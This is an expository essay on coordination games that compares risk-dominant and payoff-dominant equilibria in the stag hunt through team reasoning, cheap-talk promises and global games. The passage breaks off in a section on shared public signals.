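# Risk-dominant and payoff-dominant coordination when others' cooperation is uncertain

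## The joint action, the hedge and the belief that divides them

Some undertakings bring a high return only if enough people take part. Anyone who takes part when too few others do gets little or nothing, but could have had a moderate, dependable return by doing something else. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this is called a coordination problem. The undertaking is the *joint action* and the dependable alternative is the *hedge*. To tell which is the better choice, a person needs some idea of what the others will do.

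*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) lists several examples of this pattern: team production (a worker's effort is wasted unless enough colleagues also make an effort), public goods that need a minimum number of contributors, economic slumps caused by coordination failures, and the security dilemma between states. The pattern may also fit AI developers who are deciding whether to join others in adopting a safety standard that slows each one down or costs it money.

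### From Rousseau's hunters to a game

The standard illustration comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group sets out to catch a deer, and each hunter knows he must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed. Then a hare passes within reach of one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it and care very little that his companions lost their deer.

In a 2001 address, *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that the story leaves open how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, and whether two hunters might leave their posts at once. The game now called the stag hunt settles these points by assumption. Each hunter chooses deer or hare, one person can catch a hare without help, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a share of the deer is worth more than a hare.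 Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

Rousseau described his hunters as short-sighted people who did not think even of the next day. Van Damme and Carlsson quote the passage and admit that they credit their players with far more rationality than he did. The hunter in the game thinks ahead but may still go after the hare because he suspects that somebody else will.

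### Two stable outcomes

Suppose two players choose between the joint action and the hedge at the same moment, without talking. A player who joins gets 10 if the other joins too and 0 otherwise. A player who hedges gets 7 whatever the other does. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Other joins | Other hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
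| **Hedge** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. Joining is the best response to a player who joins, because it yields 10 rather than 7, and hedging is the best response to a player who hedges, because it yields 7 rather than 0. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own.

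Two cells of the table pass this test. If both join, a player who switches alone drops from 10 to 7. If both hedge, a player who switches alone drops from 7 to 0. The mixed cells fail because the lone joiner would rather hedge and the hedger would rather join. Both equilibria are also *strict*, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse rather than breaking even. Van Damme and Carlsson observe that strict equilibria pass even the toughest tests game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria. Those tests therefore cannot be used to choose between joining and hedging.

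The game would become the better-known *prisoner's dilemma* if hedging against a joiner gave 12 instead of 7, with everything else in the table unchanged. Hedging would then be best against a joiner (12 against 10) and against a hedger (7 against 0), so a player would not need to guess what the other was going to do. The only equilibrium would be for both to hedge, although both would prefer the 10 they could get by joining. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, rank a player's outcomes in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma the best outcome is to hold back while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, whereas in the stag hunt mutual cooperation is best. A player in the stag hunt therefore has no temptation to exploit a cooperative partner, and one who trusts the other to join does best by joining too.

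Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a probability of 0.6 that the same pair will play another. He compares a plan of always defecting with a conditional plan of cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. Two players who follow the conditional plan expect a total of 7.5 each, while a constant defector who meets one of them expects only 7. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, while a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector expects 4. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's plan. The prospect of future rounds removes the temptation to exploit a conditional cooperator, but players still need trust because the conditional plan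 is best only against someone likely to be following it too.

### The critical belief

Let p be the probability that a player assigns to the other's joining. In the running example, joining yields 10p on average and hedging yields 7. The player should therefore hedge at p = 0.5, where joining yields 5 on average, and join at p = 0.8, where it yields 8. The two options are equal when 10p = 7, so p = 0.7 is the *critical belief*, p*. Joining is the better choice when p is above p*, and hedging is better when p is below it.

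The same reasoning covers any symmetric game with two players and two options. Write a for the payoff when both join, b for joining alone, c for hedging while the other joins, and d for the payoff when both hedge. The game is a coordination game if a is greater than c and d is greater than b. Joining pays pa + (1 − p)b on average and hedging pays pc + (1 − p)d. Setting them equal gives:

p* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

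In the formula, a − c is what a player loses by abandoning the joint action while the other sticks to it, and d − b is what a player loses by taking the joint action while the other hedges. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, a survey of equilibrium concepts, writes the formula in terms of these *deviation losses*. In the running example the losses are 3 and 7, so the formula gives 7/(3 + 7) = 0.7.

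The formula also applies when the hedge's payoff depends slightly on what the other player does. In one version that van Damme discusses, joint action pays 4, joining alone pays 0, and the hedge pays 3 against a joiner and 2 against another hedger. The deviation losses are 1 and 2, so p* is two-thirds. It is also two-thirds in Skyrms's repeated game, where the losses are 0.5 and 1.

The critical belief depends only on the payoffs, but a player's choice also depends on how likely they think cooperation is. Two players with identical payoffs can therefore make opposite choices without either making a mistake, if one thinks the chance of cooperation is 0.6 and hedges while the other thinks it is 0.8 and joins. In a third equilibrium, each player joins at random with probability 0.7, the critical belief, which leaves the other indifferent. Each player's expected payoff is then 7, the same as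 from hedging. With more than two players, a single probability may not be enough, because the payoff can depend on how many others join.

### Two ways to rank the equilibria

Even if both equilibria are stable, one may be the natural choice. Theorists have mainly used two criteria to choose between them, and in the running example these lead to different equilibria.

An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Joint action, which gives each player 10, easily meets this definition. The criterion does not depend on what a player gets by joining alone. Joint action would still be payoff-dominant if the hedge gave 9.9.

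The Nash product of an equilibrium is the loss one player would suffer by deviating alone, multiplied by the loss the other would suffer by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger Nash product is *risk-dominant*. When both players join, each would lose 3 by deviating, so the product is 9. When both hedge, each would lose 7, so the product is 49. Hedging is therefore risk-dominant.

A symmetric game allows a quicker test. The hedge has the larger product exactly when p* is above one half, which means that hedging is the better reply to a fifty-fifty guess about the other player. In the example, joining is worth 5 under that guess and hedging is worth 7. Van Damme also gives a geometrical reading, using a square whose sides are the two players' beliefs, each running from 0 to 1. Both players want to join in a corner that covers 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent of the square, and both want to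 hedge in a corner that covers 49 per cent. In the remaining 42 per cent, one wants to join and the other wants to hedge.

The disagreement between the criteria depends on how good the hedge is. Joint action pays 10 in every row below and is payoff-dominant throughout.

| Hedge pays | Critical belief | Product, both join | Product, both hedge | Risk-dominant outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 81 | Both hedge |
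| 7 | 0.7 | 9 | 49 | Both hedge |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.4 | 36 | 16 | Both join |
| 2 | 0.2 | 64 | 4 | Both join |

When the hedge's payoff is less than 5, joint action is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Hauert and Miękisz describe the condition in terms of the stag hunt, where cooperation is risk-dominant as long as a hare is worth less than half a stag.

When the players' payoffs differ, the fifty-fifty test can mislead, and the product is the safer guide. Suppose one player's hedge pays 7 and the other's pays 2. The product is 3 × 8 = 24 if both join and 7 × 2 = 14 if both hedge, so joint action is risk-dominant, even though the first player would hedge on a fifty-fifty guess. The first player's caution counts for less because the partner's hedge pays so little. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) use a related idea, *p-dominance*, which measures how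 confident each player must be in the others to play a given equilibrium. In the original example, both players need confidence of at least 0.7 for joint action but only 0.3 for the hedge.

Suppose the table is changed so that each player gets a bonus of 4 whenever the other hedges. Joining alone now pays 4 and mutual hedging pays 11, while the other payoffs stay at 10 and 7. Neither player can earn the bonus by their own choice, so the deviation losses are still 3 and 7, the critical belief is still 0.7, and hedging is still risk-dominant. But mutual hedging is now payoff-dominant too, because it pays 11 against 10 for joint action. Risk dominance depends only on what a player's own choice can change, whereas payoff dominance compares what the two achieve as a pair. Van Damme accordingly describes risk dominance as resting on individual rationality and payoff dominance as relying on collective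 rationality. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed risk dominance in a 1988 book on choosing between equilibria, nevertheless ranked payoff dominance above it.

### What the players are unsure about

Both players in the example know the payoffs but not what the other will choose, which is called *strategic uncertainty*. They could also be uncertain about the payoffs. Suppose the deer is in the forest on only four days out of five. A hunt that both join is then worth 8 on average, and the critical belief rises to 7/8, or 0.875. Scouting the forest would reduce uncertainty about the deer but not about whether the other hunter will stay at his post, whereas a credible assurance from him would reduce only the latter. Uncertainty about payoffs can also add to strategic uncertainty. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that even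 a tiny private error in how each player sees the payoffs can force both to the risk-dominant choice.

A player who hedges at p = 0.5 need not dislike risk, though the term "risk dominance" may suggest otherwise, because the hedge pays 7 and joining pays 5 on average. The theory takes payoffs to measure how much a player values each outcome, so they already reflect any aversion to gambling. If 10, 7 and 0 were sums of money, and a player valued money by its square root, the critical belief would be about 0.84. Risk dominance also differs from extreme pessimism. If the hedge paid 4, a player who always expects the worst would still hedge, since 4 is more than 0, but a player with a fifty-fifty belief would join, since 5 is more than 4.

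Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show that payoff dominance is not always the intuitive guide. The player wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Mutual acceptance is payoff-dominant, yet they believe many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk. Hesitation is reasonable, since the critical belief is 0.9 when payoffs are counted in dollars. But the example is persuasive partly because the loss is so large. A $90,000 debt would ruin some people, who would be reluctant out of fear of the debt as well as doubt about the other person.

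Theorists who agree on all of this can still predict different behaviour from the same table. Some expect the joint action, because both players can see that it is best for both and can rely on each other to see it. Others expect the hedge, because joining requires more confidence in the other player than the payoffs alone can give. The rest think the payoffs determine only the critical belief, while expectations and past behaviour determine which side of it people are on and which outcome then becomes stable.

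## The case for expecting the best joint action

The two people in the running example both want the outcome that gives them 10 each, and they have no division of the payoffs to bargain over. If both are rational and understand the payoff table, it would be strange for them to settle for 7 each. Several theorists have concluded that rational people with a shared interest will reach the outcome of 10 each, and have looked for the reasoning that would lead them to it.

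### Harsanyi and Selten's ranking

Harsanyi and Selten wanted their 1988 theory to select one equilibrium in every game. Nash had argued that a rational prediction should be unique. Van Damme points out that this argument makes little sense for a game with several equilibria unless the theory can choose among them. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure compares the candidate equilibria and keeps those that the others dominate least. Payoff dominance takes priority over risk dominance, so in the running example the theory selects joint action without using the Nash products of 9 and 49.

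Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, summarise Harsanyi and Selten's argument for ranking payoff dominance above risk dominance: risk dominance matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do, and if one outcome is best for everyone, it is obvious what everyone should do. Someone who gives a rational partner a fifty-fifty chance of joining is treating the partner's choice as random. On this view, the partner has read the same table, wants the same 10 and knows that the other player wants it too, so the uncertainty that would make risk dominance relevant is absent.

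Under this ranking, adding the bonus of 4 for facing a hedger switches Harsanyi and Selten's selection from joint action to mutual hedging, which is odd because neither player can earn the bonus by their own choice. A defender of the ranking can accept this, because the bonus changes what the two players want as a pair.

A more serious problem is that the ranking does not follow from the usual assumptions about rational players. Van Damme does not find the arguments for it fully convincing. Gold and Colman explain that joining is the better choice only for a player who has a reason to expect the other to join. The other player is in the same position, so neither can find that reason by working through the other's reasoning. Harsanyi and Selten avoided this circular reasoning by adding an axiom, the *payoff-dominance principle*, which states that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium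 whenever one exists. They conceded that it was an unsatisfactory, temporary device.

The reasoning is circular even when neither option is safe. In a game that the economist Michael Bacharach named *Hi-Lo*, two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, with a critical belief of only one-third. Almost everyone chooses it, and most people would say that rationality requires it. Yet Low is the best response to Low, and any reason the standard assumptions give a player to expect High already presupposes that High will be chosen.

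Gold and Colman reject the argument that a player should choose High because, if the other player is equally likely to choose either option, High is worth 1 and Low only 0.5. If the argument were sound, the other player would follow it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the fifty-fifty guess it started from. The same objection applies to the running example, where a fifty-fifty guess favours the hedge. A player who trusted that reasoning would have to conclude that an equally rational partner was certain to hedge, rather than only 50% likely to.

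### What stands out

Thomas Schelling, who published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, studied coordination by asking what people notice. The account of his work published with the Nobel Prize (2005) credits him with shifting attention from games like chess, in which the players' interests are directly opposed, to the mix of common and conflicting interests found in almost every other decision involving several people. He asked where people would go if they had agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to name a place. The most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. This is a *focal point*, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out.

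The best joint outcome can be a focal point simply because it is the best. In Hi-Lo the pair of 2s is conspicuous, and in the running example the pair of 10s is the highest payoff either player can get. Players can rely on a focal point without proving that joining is rational, as long as they expect each other to notice it and act on it.

Gold and Colman doubt that salience gives players a reason to act. It marks out a combination of actions, but a player still has to ask why that gives them, individually, a reason to do their part, and answering "because it is salient" would be circular. The criticism is fair if the aim is to show what rationality requires, but for predicting what people will do, it is enough that salience makes them confident in each other. The confidence they need varies from one-third in Hi-Lo to 0.7 in the running example, and it would be 0.9 if the hedge returned 9.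 Schelling's visitors also had no hedge. In the running example, mutual hedging is salient too, because hedging is the only choice with a guaranteed return.

A focal point need not be the best outcome, either. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a small town. Meeting at any of three good restaurants is worth 3 to each, and meeting at a poorer one beside the railway station is worth 1. If people in the town go to the station when they have forgotten to arrange a place, Susan and Roberto may both choose the restaurant there. They would eat together, but the focal point would have led them away from the payoff-dominant outcomes.

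### Arguments from similarity

Another argument avoids the circularity by starting from the players' identical positions. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, argue that each player should assume that the other, who is equally rational and faces the same problem, will choose the same strategy, whatever it is. Anatol Rapoport and Douglas Hofstadter had used similar reasoning to defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Sasidevan and Sinha apply it to the probability with which a player takes each action, so two players with the same strategy may still act differently.

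If both players in the running example join with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 10p² − 7p + 7. This is 7 when p is 0, falls to about 5.8 when p is 0.35, and reaches its maximum of 10 when p is 1. A player who asks which strategy would be best for both to follow will therefore join. This holds for any hedge that pays less than 10.

Critics reply that this confuses correlation with causation, because two similar people may well make similar choices without one person's decision to join causing the other to join. Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists regard such reasoning as irrational. A player's own inclination to join may raise the probability that a similar partner will join, as evidence of how such people choose. But that probability still has to exceed 0.7 for joining to be the better choice, and the players' similarity is just as compatible with both hedging.

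Gold and Colman also discuss accounts of how people might coordinate, without settling whether it is rational. In *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, a player chooses as though the other could anticipate the choice and respond to it, so joining seems to bring 10 and hedging 7. In *virtual bargaining*, people work out what they would agree on if they could negotiate, and then do it. Both accounts predict joint action in the running example, but the agreement in virtual bargaining is only hypothetical, so it gives neither player grounds to expect the other to keep it. *Cognitive hierarchy* theory assumes that many people expect their partners either to choose at random or to reason only one step beyond that. It correctly predicts High in Hi-Lo, but it predicts hedging in the running example, because a player who thinks a partner is equally likely to join or hedge will hedge, and so will a player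 who expects a partner to hedge.

### Team reasoning

Bacharach and another economist, Robert Sugden, traced the problem to the questions each player asks. In standard game theory, a player asks "What do I want?" and "What should I do to achieve it, given what I expect the other to do?" In *team reasoning*, the player asks "What do we want?" and "What should I do to play my part in achieving it?" A team member looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, does their part in it. In the running example, that combination is for both to join. Team reasoning avoids the circular reasoning because a team member compares whole combinations instead of looking for the best response to a guess about the other player.

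Team reasoning is different from kindness. Suppose each player in Hi-Lo cares about the other's payoff as much as their own. The two payoffs are always equal, so this concern leaves the payoff table unchanged, and both choosing Low is still an equilibrium. The same concern does help in the running example. When one player joins and the other hedges, both now value the outcome at 3.5, the average of 0 and 7, which lowers the critical belief from 0.7 to 0.35. But mutual hedging is still an equilibrium, and two altruists who expect each other to hedge will hedge. Gold and Colman conclude that changing what people want is not enough for coordination, which also requires a change in who they take to be acting.

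If it is common knowledge that both players reason as a team (both do, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end), they join. Bacharach also considered team members who are unsure of each other. He supposed that a player has some probability of seeing the situation in terms of "we". Call this probability w, and suppose that anyone who does not think this way hedges. A team member must then compare two plans for the team, joining and hedging. If the team members hedge, everyone gets 7. If they join, the results are as follows.

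| Players who reason as a team | Probability | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both | w² | 10 |
| One | 2w(1 − w) | 3.5 |
| Neither | (1 − w)² | 7 |

Weighting the payoffs by their probabilities gives 10w² − 7w + 7, the same expression as in the symmetry argument, except that players can no longer choose the probability. At w = 0.5, the plan to join yields an average of 6, while hedging yields 7. At w = 0.8, joining yields 7.8. The two plans yield the same average at w = 0.7, which is the critical belief.

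Joining gains the team w(10w − 7) over hedging, where w is the chance that a given player is a joiner and 10w − 7 is what a joiner gains on average. Hedging pays 7 regardless of what others do, so joining doesn't affect players outside the team, and the team's calculation matches an individual's. Team reasoning was meant to remove strategic uncertainty, but a player who used to wonder whether the other would join now wonders whether the other thinks in terms of "we", and needs the same confidence as before.

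The individual's and the team's thresholds no longer match when the hedge's payoff depends on what the other player does. In van Damme's version, where joint action pays 4 and the hedge pays 3 against a joiner but 2 against a hedger, an individual's critical belief is two-thirds. The team's average payoff from joining is 3w² − w + 2, which exceeds 2 once w is above one-third. The team's threshold is lower because the team counts the extra point that a joiner gives a hedger, which an individual ignores. At w = 0.4, the team's plan raises the average payoff from 2 to 2.08, but joiners average only 1.6 while hedgers average 2.4.

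Bacharach and Sugden disagree about cases like this. In Bacharach's theory, a team member cares about the team's payoff and will accept a personal loss for it. Sugden holds that people reason as a team only to get a better result for each of them. He therefore requires assurance, meaning that a player has reason to believe that the others also identify with the group and will do their part, perhaps because of a public announcement or an existing convention. Gold and Colman read this as suggesting that w must equal 1. Sugden's condition protects team members from being let down, but it assumes a confidence in the other players that players in a stag hunt lack.

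The assumption that everyone outside the team hedges may be too pessimistic. It fits a version of the theory, by Gold and Sugden, in which only team members know w. If individual reasoners also knew that w was 0.8 and that team members would join, joining would be worth at least 8 to them, so they would join too and everyone would get 10. Bacharach also suspected that games with a single outcome that is best for everybody tend to make people think in terms of "we". If he was right, which only observation can settle, w is likely to be high in stag hunts in particular.

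Neither Bacharach nor Sugden claims that people must think as part of a team. For Bacharach, it depends on how a person happens to see the situation, and for Sugden, rationality permits it but does not demand it. Gold and Colman see "probably insuperable" problems in any attempt to prove that it is rational to identify with a group, and think that morality may offer a better foundation. Team reasoning does establish that joint action is the rational choice for people who already think of themselves as a team and are confident enough that the others do too.

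### Promises before play

People who need to coordinate can often talk to each other. For example, Susan can tell Roberto which good restaurant she is going to, and he can go there too. Economists call talk "cheap" when it costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin find it surprising that so much theory concerns people who have to coordinate without talking.

Farrell and Rabin use two tests to explain why Roberto should believe Susan. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Susan's message passes because she will want to go to the restaurant if she thinks Roberto is on his way there. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's message passes this test too, because she would gain nothing by sending Roberto somewhere she did not intend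 to eat. If it is common knowledge that people believe messages of this kind, Susan and Roberto are sure to get 3 each. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests.

On this account, an agreement to act jointly should be reliable, because each player does best by keeping it if the other does. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a stag hunt in which that conclusion is doubtful.

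| | Other joins | Other hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hedge** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In Farrell and Rabin's version, a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if she is alone and 7 if she has to compete for them. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The promise is self-committing, because if Calliope joins her, Artemis gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But even if Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits, she would like Calliope to hunt stag, since that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. She would therefore make the promise whatever she meant to do, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. The critical belief in this game is 7/8, meaning that Calliope should hunt stag only if she thinks Artemis is at least that likely to do the same. If she was less confident than that before Artemis spoke, she should still hunt rabbits afterwards.

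This argument persuaded Harsanyi to give up the payoff-dominance principle. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) instead measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selected the most likely one as the solution. Individual incentives thus took priority over what the players would prefer as a pair. An argument about promises could undermine the old principle because the principle was attractive partly on the assumption that an agreement on the best equilibrium would enforce itself. If two people cannot rely on each other after openly agreeing to join, it is hard to see how they could merely because each has noticed that joining would be best.

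Aumann's argument depends on a hedger getting 8 if the other player joins but only 7 if the other player hedges. In the running example a hedger gets 7 either way, and so gains nothing from a false promise to join. Only a player who intends to join benefits from being believed, because that player gets 10 if the other joins and 0 otherwise. The promise is not perfectly self-signalling, since a hedger has no reason to avoid making it. But even a slight dislike of lying would stop hedgers from making it, and the promise would then be good evidence that a player intends to join. If a hedger got slightly less against a joiner than against another hedger, the promise would be good evidence even without a dislike of lying, because a hedger would want the other player to hedge.

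It therefore matters which version of the stag hunt people are playing. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the game into game theory in 1969, gave the hedge a fixed payoff, and van Damme and Carlsson make a fixed payoff part of their definition. Lewis's version differs from Aumann's in whether a hedger has a motive to deceive, although Gold and Colman call the strategic properties of the two versions very similar, which is true of their equilibria. Harsanyi's reason for abandoning his principle is much weaker in games like Lewis's.

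Joseph Farrell was not convinced by Aumann's objection, even for Aumann's own game. He and Rabin grant that it has force but "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the two hunters to the stag. They point out that rational players can always treat talk as meaningless, even when nobody has a reason to lie, but that people do not behave this way. Listeners start from what the words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. People also seem to lie less than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin compare the hunters to two firms that could both profit by restricting output. An invitation to collude has the same defect as Artemis's promise, because each firm would like its rival to cut output regardless of its own plans. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence broadly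 supports the law.

Their account of self-commitment suggests a further reply. Aumann assumes that the speaker has already decided what to do, but talk can change what the speaker wants to do. If Artemis comes to think that Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag and does better to hunt stag herself, because deceiving Calliope would earn her one point less. But this reply works only if Artemis is at least 87.5 per cent sure that Calliope will act on the promise. If she is less sure, she will hunt rabbits and will have lost nothing by promising.

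More talk may help. Farrell and Rabin cite Rabin's 1994 result that, after enough rounds of talk, each player's expected payoff in every "plausible" equilibrium is at least what they would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium. In a stag hunt both players have the same favourite, so the result would guarantee each of them 10 in the running example. But it depends on assumptions about which equilibria are plausible once people have spoken, and Aumann objects to assumptions of that sort. Farrell and Rabin say that even unlimited talk does not reliably lead to an efficient outcome.

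A promise can give a listener enough confidence to join even if some promises are dishonest. Suppose Calliope thinks before they speak that there is a 60 per cent chance that Artemis will join, and that everyone who means to join says so. If every hedger makes the same promise, as Aumann supposes, her confidence stays at 60 per cent. If only half of them would make it, her confidence rises to 75 per cent. That is enough in the running example, where the promise works as long as fewer than about 64 per cent of hedgers would make it. It is not enough in Aumann's game, where fewer than about 21 per cent of hedgers would have to make the promise, and where they also have a motive to lie.

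## The case for expecting the hedge

In the running example, both players see the payoffs perfectly and always make the choice they intend. Some theorists have instead let players either misjudge the payoffs slightly or make occasional mistakes. They found that players then tend to choose a hedge worth 7, although both would prefer the 10 that joint action pays.

### How a small doubt spreads

Suppose the hedge pays h instead of 7, with the payoffs from joining unchanged. If h is above 10, hedging is *dominant*, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. If h is below 0, joining is dominant. If h is between 0 and 10, both equilibria are stable as long as h is common knowledge.

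Now suppose each player sees h with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson called this kind of game a *global game*. The players know how large the errors tend to be, but neither knows what the other has seen. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all values of h over a wide range are equally likely beforehand, and that the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

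A player who sees a value above 10 hedges. If a player sees 9.9, there is a 44 per cent chance that the other player has seen more than 10 and will certainly hedge. Joining is therefore worth at most 5.6, much less than 9.9, so that player should hedge too. Once both players have worked this out, a player who sees a slightly lower value has the same worry that the other may have seen a slightly higher one.

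A similar argument starts from the lowest values. A player who sees 0.1 knows that the other may well have seen less than 0, in which case the other would certainly join. This makes joining worth at least 4.4. Each further round of reasoning determines what players do over a wider range of values.

| Round of reasoning | Players join if they see less than | Players hedge if they see more than |
|---|---|---|
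| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 |

To find each new upper bound, a player assumes that the other player joins whenever that player sees less than the old bound. The new bound is the hedge value equal to 10 times the probability that the other player joins.

The bounds stop moving only at a value where a player who sees it is indifferent between joining and hedging, given that the other player joins below that value and hedges above it. This player cannot tell whose error is larger, so the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or lower value. The other therefore joins with probability one half, which makes joining worth 5. The player is indifferent only if the hedge is also worth 5, so both bounds converge on 5. A hedge worth 7 is above this cut-off, so both players choose it.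 With smaller errors, the bounds move in smaller steps and take more rounds to converge, but the cut-off is still 5.

Risk dominance gives the same cut-off, and van Damme and Carlsson proved that the two agree in all games with two players and two options, provided the errors are small enough. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, points out that people who decide separately will generally fail to coordinate efficiently. Here the players would both gain by joining at any h below 10, but they hedge when h is between 5 and 10.

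Gold and Colman's objection to reasoning from a fifty-fifty guess does not apply here, because only a player exactly at the cut-off thinks the other is equally likely to hedge or not. A player who sees 7 thinks there is about a 1 in 400 chance that the other saw less than 5, and so is almost certain that the other will hedge.

### Why near-certainty is not enough

The remote possibility that h exceeds 10 matters even to two players who both see 7. Van Damme and Carlsson explain why with Rousseau's hunters, who look around and estimate how many hares are in the forest. A hunter who thinks there are not quite enough hares to justify abandoning the deer may still suspect that another hunter thinks there are. A hunter who sees fewer hares may suspect that someone else has this suspicion, and so on down to quite low estimates.

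Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe the problem in terms of *common p-belief*, a weaker form of common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. Suppose both players see 7 and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Both are at least 90 per cent confident that the hedge is worth less than 10, and at least 90 per cent confident that the other is too, but the chain stops after three layers. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it stops after 16. If p is above one half, the chain always stops somewhere, however small the errors are.

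P-dominance is useful here because private readings of h cannot create common belief at the 70 per cent level that joint action requires in the original example, but they can at the 30 per cent level that hedging requires. More generally, in a game with two players and two options, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if the confidence levels it requires of the two players add up to less than 1 (Yildiz, *Global Games*).

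The rule also covers players with different hedges. In the earlier case of hedges worth 7 and 2, joint action requires confidence of 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9, so the rule agrees with the Nash products. Oyama (2024) explains in *Global Games* why the sum matters. The players may have different cut-offs, but the probabilities that they assign, each at their own cut-off, to the other's joining must add up to 1. So if one player needs little confidence to join, the other can have a good deal.

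People can arrive at the hedge even if they don't reason through every step. Settling the choice at 7 takes seven rounds of reasoning with a standard deviation of 0.5 and more than twenty with 0.1. But Morris and Shin note that a player can reach the same answer by estimating h, treating the other's choice as a coin toss and picking the better option. At 7, that option is to hedge. The longer reasoning is needed to show that hedging is the only rational choice.

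### More than two players

The cut-off argument also applies to ten players, each of whom must judge how many of the other nine will join. A player who sees exactly the cut-off value has no idea how their reading ranks among the ten, so all ten ranks are equally likely. Everyone with a lower reading joins, so the number of other joiners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. In a very large population, every share of joiners from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

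Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who recommended treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. It is a precise belief, unlike the ambiguous beliefs discussed in the next section. For a player away from the cut-off, it is usually wrong, since most of the others are likely to be on the same side as that player. But a player who acts on it still makes the right choice, provided that joining becomes more attractive as h falls and as more people join.

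Suppose each joiner gets 10 if enough of the ten players join, and nothing otherwise. The cut-off depends on how many joiners are needed.

| Joiners needed, out of ten | Chance of success with every number of other joiners equally likely | Cut-off value of the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 8 | 30% | 3 |
| 6 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 70% | 7 |
| 3 | 80% | 8 |

If the project needs all ten players, they will join only if the hedge is worth less than 1, but if it needs only three, they will join even when the hedge is worth 7. The case for expecting the hedge is therefore strongest when one absentee can ruin the project and weak when a few participants can carry it out.

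The last row also shows that comparing the products of deviation losses can give a different answer from the global game, although the two methods agree when there are two players. When three joiners are enough and the hedge is worth 7, the deviation losses are still 3 and 7, so all-hedge has the larger product, yet players in the global game join. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several ways of extending risk dominance to larger groups and find that they generally disagree. If all ten must join, the cut-off is 5 when comparing products, about 1.8 under Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure, and 1 in the global game. The cut-off is 0.02 if each player instead expects the other nine to toss separate coins.

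The methods differ mainly in how correlated players expect the others' choices to be. If each of the nine others chooses as if by a separate coin flip, they will almost never all choose the same way. In a global game, everyone estimates the same h, so the others' choices are correlated, and one player's willingness to join is a sign that others are willing too. All four methods predict hedging when the project needs everyone and the hedge pays 7, so the disagreement matters most for projects that can succeed without everyone.

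Knowing the payoffs may also not be enough to predict what a few actors of very different size will do. Oyama reproduces a table of known results in which, when players have two options, the form of the errors never affects the outcome for any number of identical players, but can affect it when the players differ, even if there are only three. Morris and Shin describe a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on which side is better informed.

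### When everyone hears the same news

Players may also learn about the hedge from a shared source, such as a published forecast. If the forecast is precise enough, each player can be confident that the others expect about the same value of h, and the doubts no longer lead to a single cut-off.

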